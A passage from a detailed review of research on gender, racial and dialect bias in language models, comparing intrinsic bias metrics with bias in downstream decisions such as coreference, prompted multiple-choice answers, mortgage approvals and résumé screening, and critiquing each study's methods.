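Bias from pretraining therefore carried over to the task when the fine-tuning data contained nothing about the word. Either the pretraining text or the fine-tuning data could produce the bias alone, which helps explain why correcting only one of them had so little effect.

### Decodability and the last layer

The intrinsic metrics discussed so far measure associations. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, instead measured decodability, with the compression score that Mendelson and Belinkov had applied to cues in language inference. They also reversed the order of the earlier experiments, first changing the task's training data and then examining the fine-tuned model's vectors. Finally, they froze the language model and retrained only the last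 layer, the classifier that turns vectors into answers, on the original data.

The table shows RoBERTa results averaged over ten or more runs. For coreference, bias is the F1 gap on WinoBias, in percentage points. For occupations, it is the correlation between an occupation's true-positive-rate gap and its share of women.

| Task and training data | Compression | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
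|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, original | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
| Coreference, names removed | 2.07 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Coreference, gender-swapped copies added | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 |
| Coreference, both changes | 1.54 | 2.42 | 2.86 |
| Occupations, original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Occupations, rarer gender repeated | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Occupations, commoner gender cut | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Occupations, gender words scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

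In coreference, compression tracked bias closely, accounting for 82% of the variation in the F1 gap ($R^2 = 0.82$), compared with 25% for CEAT. In occupation prediction, compression accounted for only 5% of the variation in the measure shown in the table, rising to 30% after retraining.

The probes for the two tasks tested for different things, which may explain much of the contrast. For coreference, the probe predicted whether a job was stereotypically male or female from the job word's vector, with the pronoun hidden. It therefore tested for a stereotype, and it used the same WinoBias sentences as the task. For occupations, the probe predicted the gender of the person in the biography, which a model can encode without linking it to any job. The high figure for coreference also comes from only four kinds of training data, two of which had clearly lower compression and bias than the others.

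Orgad and colleagues more than halved the bias by removing some biographies of the more common gender in each occupation, but most of it returned when they retrained the last layer. They call such debiasing superficial because the language model's vectors had hardly changed. When they trained a classifier on balanced biographies without fine-tuning RoBERTa, the correlation between each occupation's gap and its share of women was just 0.15, so a last layer evidently doesn't have to use the gender information that remains in the vectors. The bias returned only because they trained the new last layer on unbalanced data, so the danger is mainly for developers who reuse a debiased model for another purpose. Refitting the occupation classifier in the *LEACE* experiment also restored much of the gap.

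These results conflict with those of Steed and colleagues, who found that balancing the same dataset had little effect on the same model. This may be because Steed and colleagues had already removed the pronouns. Orgad and colleagues balanced biographies that still contained them, so balancing could stop the model from using the most obvious sign of gender. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two also measured bias differently.

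### People mentioned and people writing

Cabello and colleagues argue that a more basic problem would remain even with well-matched metrics, because WinoBias measures bias toward the people a sentence mentions, not the people who write it. Their thought experiment shows how a model can have one of these biases without the other.

Imagine four groups of people, from the north, east, west and south, who write with only seven words. Each group uses the name of one other group as a term of disapproval. The table shows how often each group uses each word.

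| Writers | "northern" | "eastern" | "western" | "southern" | Another negative word | A positive word | A neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| East | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| West | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| South | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A sentiment classifier trained on this text learns that "northern" is negative. If the groups are equally large, the word makes up one sixteenth of all text, and half of all text is negative, so

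$$P(\text{northern} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{1/16}{1/2} = \frac{1}{8}$$

while its probability in positive or neutral text is zero. The classifier has a strong association bias against all four groups, but it labels every word correctly for every group of writers.

Now suppose that a developer removes the bias against northerners by making "northern" equally likely under all three labels. The word no longer provides any evidence of sentiment. If the classifier treats the labels as equally common, it can only guess, and it will be right a third of the time. Southern writers use the word in a quarter of their text, so accuracy for them falls to

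$$0.75 + 0.25 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.83$$

Accuracy for northern writers stays at 100%, because they never use the word. The repair has created a gap of 17 percentage points at the expense of southerners, without helping northerners as writers. (A classifier that knew negative text was commoner would still guess correctly for a single word, but it would have lost evidence that it might need in longer texts.)

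Northerners may still benefit when others write about them. The original classifier would lean towards calling a new, neutral sentence about a northern bakery negative, and the repaired one would not. Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on which of these effects matters in the application.

Removing an association helps a group's own writers only if they use words about their group more often than other people do, or in different ways. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption, and they found little support for it in earlier research. For instance, the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a user of Chinese social media is a young woman, and Democrats on Twitter mention Trump and the Republican Party more often than Republicans do. Reclaimed slurs are an exception, since members of the group use them differently from everyone else, but they are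 too rare to explain most differences in accuracy.

They also compared association bias in 13 language models with the models' accuracy for men and women. To measure accuracy, they counted how often a model's first choice for the missing word in a sentence matched the answers men had given, and how often it matched women's. Models with stronger gender associations did not consistently have larger accuracy gaps between men and women. For example, RoBERTa's base version had one of the stronger associations on a measure based on word probabilities, but one of the smallest gaps.

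The experiment supports this conclusion less strongly than the argument does. For every model, agreement with men and agreement with women differed by at most 1.63 percentage points, so there was little unfairness to predict. Cabello and colleagues also report only the signs of the correlations. The association metrics gave conflicting results too. The largest version of ALBERT, another relative of BERT, had nearly the lowest bias on the metric based on probabilities and the highest on one of the two based on vectors.

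A low score on an intrinsic metric therefore does not guarantee equal accuracy for different groups of people, as Shen and colleagues found for decodability.

### Bias in prompted models

All the task classifiers described so far learned from labelled examples, which could introduce or override a bias. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so bias might carry over to the task more directly. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

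They used one metric on both sides. For each of the 40 occupations in WinoBias, they compared how often a model chose it in sentences with a male and with a female pronoun:

$$\text{bias}_o = P(\text{model chooses } o \mid \text{male pronoun}) - P(\text{model chooses } o \mid \text{female pronoun})$$

A model that chose "nurse" in 30% of the sentences with "he" and 80% of those with "she" would score −50 points, the difference between the two percentages. The intrinsic measurement compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two occupations in a sentence. The task was a multiple-choice question, with either no examples or three solved ones.

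The correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 for every model. It was also high for age (at least 0.98) in a different set of questions, but lower for religion (0.69) and nationality (0.42). The size of the bias often changed, however. These are the averages across occupations, ignoring whether the bias favoured men or women:

| Model | Intrinsic | Prompt without examples | Prompt with three examples |
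|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 36.9% | 27.8% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 22.0% | 9.9% | 11.2% |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 29.5% | 28.2% | 27.1% |

The larger Llama model lost more than half of its bias when it answered a multiple-choice question. The correlation can still be high, because it shows only that the same occupations have the strongest biases in the same directions. If prompting halved every score, the correlation would be 1.

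Instructions could also change the pattern. When the prompt to the smaller Llama model stated the opposite of a stereotype, for example that most people in a stereotypically female job were men, average bias fell to 9.3% and the correlation became −0.47. No prompt worked reliably across models and types of bias. With Falcon, a similar instruction left the correlation at 0.87.

Sivakumar and colleagues use two measurements so similar that comparing them is close to testing whether a model answers the same question consistently in two formats. Their result shows that a multiple-choice prompt does not by itself remove a stereotype, but not that an intrinsic score could predict how the model will treat job applicants, for example. They also do not claim that the intrinsic bias causes the bias in the task.

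### Unlearning stereotypes before a decision

A stronger test is to reduce a model's stereotypes and then see whether its decisions improve. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, did this with versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi that had 2 to 8 billion parameters. They started with questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", to which the possible answers were "women" and "men", and trained each model with a loss that has four parts:

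$$L = -a\,L_1 + b\,L_2 + c\,L_3 + d\,L_4$$

The first part makes the stereotyped answer less likely, and the second makes the opposite answer more likely. The third penalises the squared difference between the two answers' probabilities, and the fourth keeps the model close to its original behaviour on neutral questions. The constants $a$ to $d$ weight the four parts.

The third part was essential because without it Gemma's bias reversed, and the model went from preferring the stereotyped answer to giving it almost no probability. With the third part included, the average difference between the two probabilities fell from 0.61 to 0.09 for Gemma, from 0.56 to 0.06 for Llama and from 0.42 to 0.03 for Phi.

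Arzaghi and colleagues then fine-tuned the original and altered models on three standard datasets, in which the task was to predict a person's employment, income or credit risk. They turned each person's record into text that stated the person's sex. The table shows how far each classifier departed from equalised odds, before and after unlearning:

| Model | Employment | Income | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
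| Llama | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| Phi | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

Equalised odds and demographic parity each improved in eight of the nine cases, and accuracy did not change significantly. The difference in accuracy between men and women shrank in seven cases, which was not statistically significant. Most improvements were small, and the largest changes, both improvements and declines, were on credit risk, the smallest dataset. The significance test used only the direction of each change and treated the results as independent, although they came from the same three datasets.

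Unlearning also helped when the researchers kept the language model's weights fixed and trained a logistic regression on its vectors, with 24 of 27 comparisons improving. Adding copies of the training records with the person's gender reversed improved the results further in most cases.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and matched metrics

The absence of fine-tuning cannot explain all of the positive results, because Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned their models and still found an improvement. Leaving out fine-tuning also does not guarantee a strong correlation. Cao and colleagues measured the sentiment and toxicity of text generated by models with no task training, and the correlations with their original intrinsic metrics were as inconsistent as those for fine-tuned classifiers.

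Bias in a pretrained model correlates more strongly with bias in a task when the metrics for the two are better matched. Matching the words used in both metrics raised the correlation to about 0.9 for coreference with static embeddings and for gender in the toxicity of generated text. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences and the same score to measure both kinds of bias. Orgad and colleagues found their strongest relationship when the probe tested for the stereotype that the model could use in the task. However, matching made little difference for hate speech.

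The studies also correlate different things. Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within one model, whereas Cao and colleagues compared whole models. A model can favour men for the same jobs before and after adaptation even if ranking models by intrinsic bias doesn't predict which will be fairest in use. Steed and colleagues also compared occupations within one fine-tuned model, and their correlation of 0.43 was far below the 0.94 for prompted models. But they used different metrics before and after fine-tuning, and a different task, so fine-tuning may not explain the lower correlation.

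The difference between Steed and colleagues' results and those of Arzaghi and colleagues is harder to explain, since both groups reduced bias before fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues removed a direction from the word embeddings and tested the model on biographies without pronouns. Arzaghi and colleagues retrained the whole model on questions about money and work, then tested it on decisions about the same subjects, with each person's sex stated. The closer match between retraining and test may explain the difference, but Arzaghi and colleagues did not check this by unlearning stereotypes on an unrelated subject. Sivakumar and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on WinoBias and then apply the same metric again, so the separate effect of fine-tuning remains unknown.

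## Surnames, dialect and mortgage applications in large language models

A prompted model can make a decision about a person directly from a written description. If the model links a surname with wealth or a dialect with crime, the link may have no effect on its decisions. Whether it does could depend largely on what else the description contains.

### Questions with and without enough evidence

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built around this difference, with 58,492 multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Each question tests a documented stereotype. In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the model is asked who was forgetful. The ambiguous version says nothing more, so the right answer is "unknown". The other version adds that the older organiser eagerly greeted everyone, while the younger one could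 not remember some members' names. The right answer is then the 22-year-old, and a model that chooses the 78-year-old has followed the stereotype against the evidence.

Every question also has a reversed form, here "Who was not forgetful?" A model that always picks the older person, whatever the question, has a preference for one label but not the stereotype about memory. The bias score therefore combines both forms. If $n_p$ is the number of answers that name a person and $n_b$ is the number of those that fit the stereotype, then

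$$s = 2\,\frac{n_b}{n_p} - 1$$

For ambiguous questions, Parrish and colleagues multiply $s$ by the error rate, because biased answers do more harm when they occur more often. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 ambiguous questions and names a person in the other 40, and 30 of those 40 answers fit the stereotype. Then $s$ is 0.5, the error rate is 0.4 and the final score is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$.

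The 2021 models often named a person without evidence, and between 56% and 77% of those guesses fitted the stereotype. The share was higher for the more capable models. When they had evidence, the models were usually right, but they were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer agreed with the stereotype.

Later models learned to give the correct answer to ambiguous questions, "not enough info". Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that GPT-4 did so 98% of the time. With a 2% error rate, the bias score cannot exceed 0.02 in either direction, even if every error leans the same way. Parrish and colleagues had warned that a low score does not prove a model is unbiased, because the benchmark has only a few dozen templates per category and covers only stereotypes common in the United States.

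BBQ scores are based on a model's answers but not their probabilities, which can make a slight preference look like a strong one. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, examined six "decision models", a new type of model that returns a probability for each permitted answer so that software can act on the most likely one. On ambiguous BBQ questions about gender, Perplexity's pplx-decider gave the stereotyped person an average of 65% of the probability it assigned to the two people. But when its top answer named someone, it named the stereotyped person 81% of the time.

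Developers of these models recommend acting only on confident answers, which for three options can mean a probability of at least two thirds. Applying that threshold removed 27 of the 43 answers in which pplx-decider named a person, but all 16 that remained fitted the stereotype. Other models were more cautious, and Jev, from TypeSafe AI, never named anyone in response to these questions.

### Dialect as the only evidence

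BBQ names the groups openly, so a model can learn to recognise such questions. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested models without mentioning race. They adapted the matched guise technique, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects or languages. The models received a tweet in African American English (AAE), such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or its equivalent in standard American English, which begins "I am so happy".

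The researchers placed each tweet $t$ in a prompt $v$, such as "a person who says $t$ tends to be", and recorded the probability of a following word $x$, such as "intelligent":

$$P(x \mid v(t))$$

They compared these probabilities between 2,019 AAE tweets and their translations, and between unrelated tweets in the two dialects. The second comparison is less controlled but more realistic, because applicants do not write the same message in different dialects. The 12 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

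The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". In surveys in 1933 and 1951, these were also among the five adjectives Americans chose most often to describe African Americans. However, when Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the strongest associations were all positive. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text indicated that the models were not simply reacting to non-standard writing.

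The next tests concerned jobs and crime. The models linked AAE speakers less strongly with occupations in general, and the occupations they did link with AAE tended to have lower prestige. Cook, soldier and guard were among those most associated with AAE, while psychologist, professor and economist were among those least associated with it. In two invented trials, the defendant's tweet was the only evidence:

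| Decision | AAE | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict a person accused of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentence a convicted murderer to death, not life | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The job test is very similar to the association test, since it compares the probabilities of occupations in much the same way as the association test compares those of adjectives. The trials are closer to decisions, but they resemble ambiguous BBQ questions without the correct answer, which is that there isn't enough information. The models had to choose between conviction and acquittal even though a tweet about bad dreams is no evidence of guilt. The results therefore show that dialect can change a decision when there is nothing else to go on, but not how it would affect a case with witnesses and documents.

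Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether two common ways of improving models, making them larger and training them on human feedback, reduce prejudice. Larger models were better at processing AAE and showed less prejudice when race was explicit, but more prejudice against the dialect. Training on human feedback rewards a model for answers that people prefer. When race was explicit, the favourability of the strongest associations with African Americans rose from 0.22 for GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 to 2. The favourability of the associations with dialect hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03.

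Evidence from newer models mostly concerns associations. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o-mini still link African Americans with stereotypes about their upbringing, but this finding does not show how the models would decide a case. These models are newer than the ones Hofmann and colleagues tested but old by the standards of late 2026.

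### Word associations and forced comparisons

Bai and colleagues looked for a direct link between a model's associations and its decisions. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In their word association test, the model receives a list of words and writes one of two group labels next to each. Let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the labels, $X_a$ and $X_b$ the words stereotypically linked with each, and $N(s, X)$ the number of words from $X$ that the model pairs with $s$. The score is

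$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(s_a, X_a)}{N(s_a, X_a) + N(s_a, X_b)} + \frac{N(s_b, X_b)}{N(s_b, X_a) + N(s_b, X_b)} - 1$$

In one response, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects. That gives a score of $5/7 + 5/7 - 1 = 0.43$. In another, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", which gives the maximum score of 1.

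Bai and colleagues call this implicit bias, by analogy with the psychological test behind the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) distinguish it from intrinsic bias, explaining that "implicit" describes how openly a bias appears and "intrinsic" describes where it is located. The word association test uses a model's answers, so it works on models whose vectors are not public.

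The matching decision test has the model write short profiles of two people and then divide two roles between them. For example, GPT-4 described a married couple, Julia and Ben, and had to recommend one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. The models made significantly more stereotypical than counter-stereotypical choices for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 tended to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names for lower-status jobs and candidates with Caucasian names for higher-status jobs.

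Bai and colleagues connected the two tests by having GPT-4 complete both in a single prompt. Each one-unit increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. Scores based on OpenAI's embeddings predicted the decisions less well, but those embeddings came from separate models because GPT-4's own were not available.

This is the most direct positive evidence that associations and decisions are correlated, but the design makes a correlation more likely. GPT-4's own word list was still in the prompt when it made the decision, so part of the correlation may reflect consistency within one response. The decisions also reused the content of the word lists. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test less realistic, but argue that it also shows why a bias test should resemble the decision it is meant to predict.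 Matching the two measures also strengthened correlations in several of the earlier studies of pretrained models.

The comparison itself increased the bias. When GPT-4 considered one person at a time and answered yes or no, it agreed 91% of the time that women should study science and 100% of the time that they should study the humanities. Some larger differences remained, as it approved unfavourable assignments for 85% of people from marginalised groups and 59% of others, and favourable assignments for 97% and 93% respectively. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) extends this finding to dialect, using the same paired tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. Models showed more bias when they rated tweets next to their equivalents in the other dialect than when they rated them separately.

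Asking a model to rank two job applicants is therefore a different test from asking it to score each one separately. Dividing two roles between two people also leaves no neutral answer, because any choice either follows the stereotype or reverses it.

### Chilean surnames

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured associations and decisions separately, and gave the models relevant evidence about each person. The social signal was a Chilean surname. Earlier research on more than four million residents of Santiago had found that some surnames are concentrated in wealthy neighbourhoods. The 2026 paper used ten of these elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames were a control, in case a model reacted to elite names only because they are unusual.

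In the association test, a model had to divide 100 points among possible types of university and secondary school for a person with a given surname. The score was the average number of points given to high-status types. A second version let the model reply that a surname did not give enough information.

Abdullah X generated 192 profiles of applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, each with four pieces of relevant evidence. Eight models scored every profile with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name. Together with further tests, this produced 1,032 responses per model, or 8,256 in total.

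| Model | Extra high-status points for elite over common surnames | Difference in decision score | The same difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | −0.01 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.07 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −1.37 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.54 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.03 | −0.021 |
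| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.15 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −1.27 | −0.034 |

Elite surnames received more high-status points than rare ones in all eight models, so rarity does not explain the association. Yet Gemini and Claude, which had the strongest associations, gave elite and common surnames almost identical decision scores.

A difference may fail to reach statistical significance only because the data are too noisy. Abdullah X therefore also tested whether the results ruled out effects of 0.10 standard deviations or more in either direction, and they did for five models. The estimates for the two GPT models were too imprecise to rule out such effects, although neither model showed an advantage for elite surnames. Llama showed a small advantage for elite surnames that was just significant before correction for multiple tests.

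The models also differed in whether they inferred status when allowed to abstain. Gemini inferred a status for every elite surname and for none of the others. GPT-5.4 Mini always abstained, although it had given elite surnames 40.8 extra points when it had to answer. Abstaining is therefore no evidence that a model lacks the association, and Gemini did not act on the association even though it stated it.

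Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20 ($p = 0.63$). This is weak evidence by itself, because with eight models a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. The models also used very different scoring scales, and using the standardised differences in the table instead of the raw ones changes the correlation to −0.19. A finer comparison of 80 combinations of surname pair and model gave a correlation of 0.07. Most of the decision effects were close to zero, so there was little for any association score to predict. The individual rows provide better evidence, because they show association differences of more than 50 points with no measurable difference in treatment.

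Qwen's scores were lower when a profile included a surname than when the same profile had no name, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. Comparing only elite and common surnames would not have revealed this effect.

The main limit is that every profile contained explicit evidence, even in the variation that removed the instructions on how to weight it. No difference between elite and common surnames remained significant after correction in that variation either. BBQ suggests that stereotypes matter most when evidence is missing, a condition this study did not test. The profiles were also synthetic and tidier than real applications. Abdullah X planned to repeat some runs, add an English-language version and try another provider for DeepSeek, but cancelled these checks because spending had reached $7.10, above a preset limit of $6.75.

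This study differs from those of Hofmann and colleagues and of Bai and colleagues in the evidence given to the models, the form of the question, the social signal and the age of the models. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ. A clearer test would give the same models the same surnames and remove the evidence one piece at a time.

Small effects appear in other current models. Havinga changed only the stated gender in 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, across people of varying ages and races. Five of the six decision models slightly favoured women over men, by at most 1.5 percentage points on average. Swapping a man for a woman changed the top answer in 34 to 110 of 3,150 pairs, depending on the model. Some of Jev's changes were noise, since it also changed 135 of 9,450 answers when given the same request twice. Pplx-decider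 was among the five models that favoured women, although its answers to ambiguous BBQ questions about gender mostly followed stereotypes. A stereotype score therefore does not indicate which group a model's decisions will favour.

### Equal mortgage decisions and unequal vectors

Abdullah X examined only what the models wrote. In the preliminary draft *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) also examined the vectors inside a model that treats two groups equally. They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. Each application listed a credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. The main model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, could answer only "A" to approve or "B" to deny.

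Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in 22 of the 1,500 pairs. It approved only the application with the white name in 12 of these and only the one with the Black name in 10. If names made no difference, each of the 22 pairs would be equally likely to favor either name, and a split of 12 to 10 is consistent with chance ($p = 0.83$). The names also did not significantly affect Gemma's confidence, measured as the gap between its scores for "A" and "B". Gemma did approve more applications as credit scores rose above about 600.

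To see whether Gemma still registered the difference in names, Tripathy and Buckmann recorded its vector at the last position of the prompt, where it produces its answer. For each layer $l$, they subtracted the vector for the white name from the vector for the Black name and averaged over all $N$ pairs:

$$\mu^l = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h^l_{i,B} - h^l_{i,W}\right)$$

The length of this difference vector grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a racial signal that the model amplifies and then suppresses before it answers. But the vectors representing the applications also grow through the layers. The difference was only about 1% of the size of an application's vector both at layer 24, where it started to increase, and at layer 46, where it peaked, so between those layers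 the signal grew roughly in proportion to the vectors.

### Steering as a causal test

A difference between vectors may have no influence on the answer, just as a probe can detect information that a model never uses. Steering tests for such influence by changing the vector while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h}^l = h^l + d\,\alpha\,\mu^l$$

Here $d$ is 1 to push an application towards the average for Black names and −1 to push it towards the average for white names, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. The remaining layers then run as usual, so if the decision changes, the added vector caused it.

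Tripathy and Buckmann steered 100 pairs of applications, including 32 applications with white names that Gemma had approved. Steering these 32 applications towards the Black average with a strength of 40 turned almost all the approvals into denials, but only at layers 18 to 24. Steering had little effect at later layers, where the difference vector was longest.

They then added the vector from layer 46 at layer 24. A strength of just 10 reversed all 32 approvals, so the difference in the late layers was not merely noise. But the layer 46 vector is much longer than layer 24's own, so the same strength makes a larger change, and the result does not show that the late vector carries a clearer signal about race.

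To check whether any two sets of names would produce a difference vector that disrupts the model, Tripathy and Buckmann built placebo vectors from pairs of names within the same racial group. These were much shorter and reversed far fewer approvals, so not every change of name has such an effect. But a shorter vector also gives a weaker push at the same strength, so a stricter placebo would scale the within-race vector to the length of the original.

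The direction of the push also mattered. In Gemma, pushing applications with Black names towards the white average had much less effect, whether Gemma had originally approved or denied them. If steering worked only by disrupting the model, a push of the same length in the opposite direction should have had a similar effect.

The pattern reversed in Qwen2.5-14B. This model also treated the pairs equally and had a growing difference vector, but steering was most effective on applications with Black names, which the researchers pushed towards the white average, and it worked best in later layers rather than the middle ones. The reversal makes it hard to read the vector as a single stereotype about Black borrowers that is present but suppressed in both models. Steering disrupted the output of a third model, Llama-3.1-8B. At the layers that responded to steering, "A" and "B" together received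 less than half of the probability, so the changes in the model's decisions were not reliable.

### What could sway a decision and what does

A deeper problem is that the push was much stronger than the typical effect of a name. Because $\mu^l$ is the average difference between Black and white names, a strength of 1 is roughly what changing the name does in an ordinary application. The smallest nonzero strength Tripathy and Buckmann tested was 5, and the near-complete reversals with a layer's own vector required 40. If the vector is about 1% of the size of the representation, a strength of 40 changes the representation by about 40% of its size, which no applicant's name would do.

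Such a result can be consistent with equal treatment, as an invented example shows. Suppose Gemma's score for "approve" exceeds its score for "deny" by 3, and each unit of steering strength reduces the gap by 0.08. At a strength of 40, the gap falls by 3.2, to -0.2, and Gemma denies the application. An ordinary change of name reduces the gap by only 0.08, to 2.92, so Gemma still approves it. Steering magnifies an effect that may be too small to change any real decision, or that another part of the model may normally cancel.

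The experiment therefore shows that Gemma's decisions are sensitive to this direction, but not that race influences them in normal use. The matched pairs are better evidence about normal use, and outcomes did not differ within them. Tripathy and Buckmann accept this, but worry that an audit of outcomes alone cannot reveal that a model holds information which could change its decisions under other conditions. That concern is reasonable, but a large response to a very strong push is weak evidence of how likely those conditions are.

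Tripathy and Buckmann also tried to trace the internal difference to specific features. They searched four of Gemma's layers with sparse autoencoders, the tool behind SHIFT, and found no features that clearly represented race. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it. Either way, a developer could not repair the model by switching off a few racial features, the way Marks and colleagues switched off gender features in the biography classifier.

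Adding a vector can show that a model would respond to a signal. To test whether it already does, researchers must remove the signal from a model that treats groups differently and check whether the difference shrinks, as they have done with hiring decisions.

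## Hiring decisions by large language models

In hiring tests, unlike in the mortgage test, a candidate's group often changes a language model's decision. Researchers measure the effect with a résumé audit, a method economists developed to study human employers. In the original method, researchers send employers fictitious applications that match in education and experience but carry names typical of different groups, then compare response rates. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two American experiments. In one from 2004, applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A later one, with some 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, found a gap of 1.6 points between applications to the same employer.

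Gao and colleagues replaced the employer with a language model. They gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings and asked whether to advance the candidate to a phone interview. Only pairs with different answers for the two names reveal a preference. With GPT-3.5, the oldest model, 953 of these pairs favoured the white name and 443 the Black one, a gap of 2.12 points across all pairs. McNemar's test checks whether such an uneven split could be chance:

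$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(510-1)^2}{1396} \approx 186$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are the two counts, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Of the 12 newer models tested for gender, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their older generation consists of GPT-3.5 alone. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) reports that both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 preferred white women's names for most of 40 occupations when they had to choose among candidates. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so a model's age does not fully explain which group it favours.

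### Ranking résumés by similarity

Some hiring systems rank résumés the way a search engine ranks web pages, without prompting a model for a decision. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) simulated such systems in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. An embedding model turns the job description and each résumé into vectors, and the program selects the résumés whose vectors are closest to the description's. A biography classifier could give little weight to the gender information in a vector, but this ranking depends directly on the vectors, so if a name moves a résumé's vector away from the job description, the candidate drops in the ranking.

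Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 public résumés and compared them with 571 job descriptions, using three embedding models built on Mistral-7B. They averaged the similarity of résumé $r$ and job description $d$ over ten wordings $t$ of the instruction:

$$\text{sim}(r,d) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} \langle v_r, v_{d_t} \rangle$$

They then selected the top 10% of résumés for each job and tested whether either group was over-represented. With nine occupations and three models, each comparison involved 27 tests.

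| Groups compared | Tests favouring the first | Tests favouring the second | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of tests, not of candidates. White men were over-represented in every test that compared them with Black men, but some of the selected résumés could still have had Black men's names. Wilson and Caliskan nevertheless write in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), a summary for the Brookings Institution, that Black men's names were "selected 0% of the time" when compared with white men's. The percentages for race also cannot be exact shares of 27 tests, since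 8.6% of 27 is about 2.3.

The result for race depends on the choice of names. To reflect the American population, Wilson and Caliskan first chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black ones. When they used equally rare white names, the result reversed, with 51.9% of tests favouring Black names and 22.2% favouring white ones. The models therefore seem to respond partly to how common a name is, a spurious cue correlated with race. Black applicants could still be at a disadvantage in practice if their names are rarer, but a remedy that removes only racial information might miss the cause.

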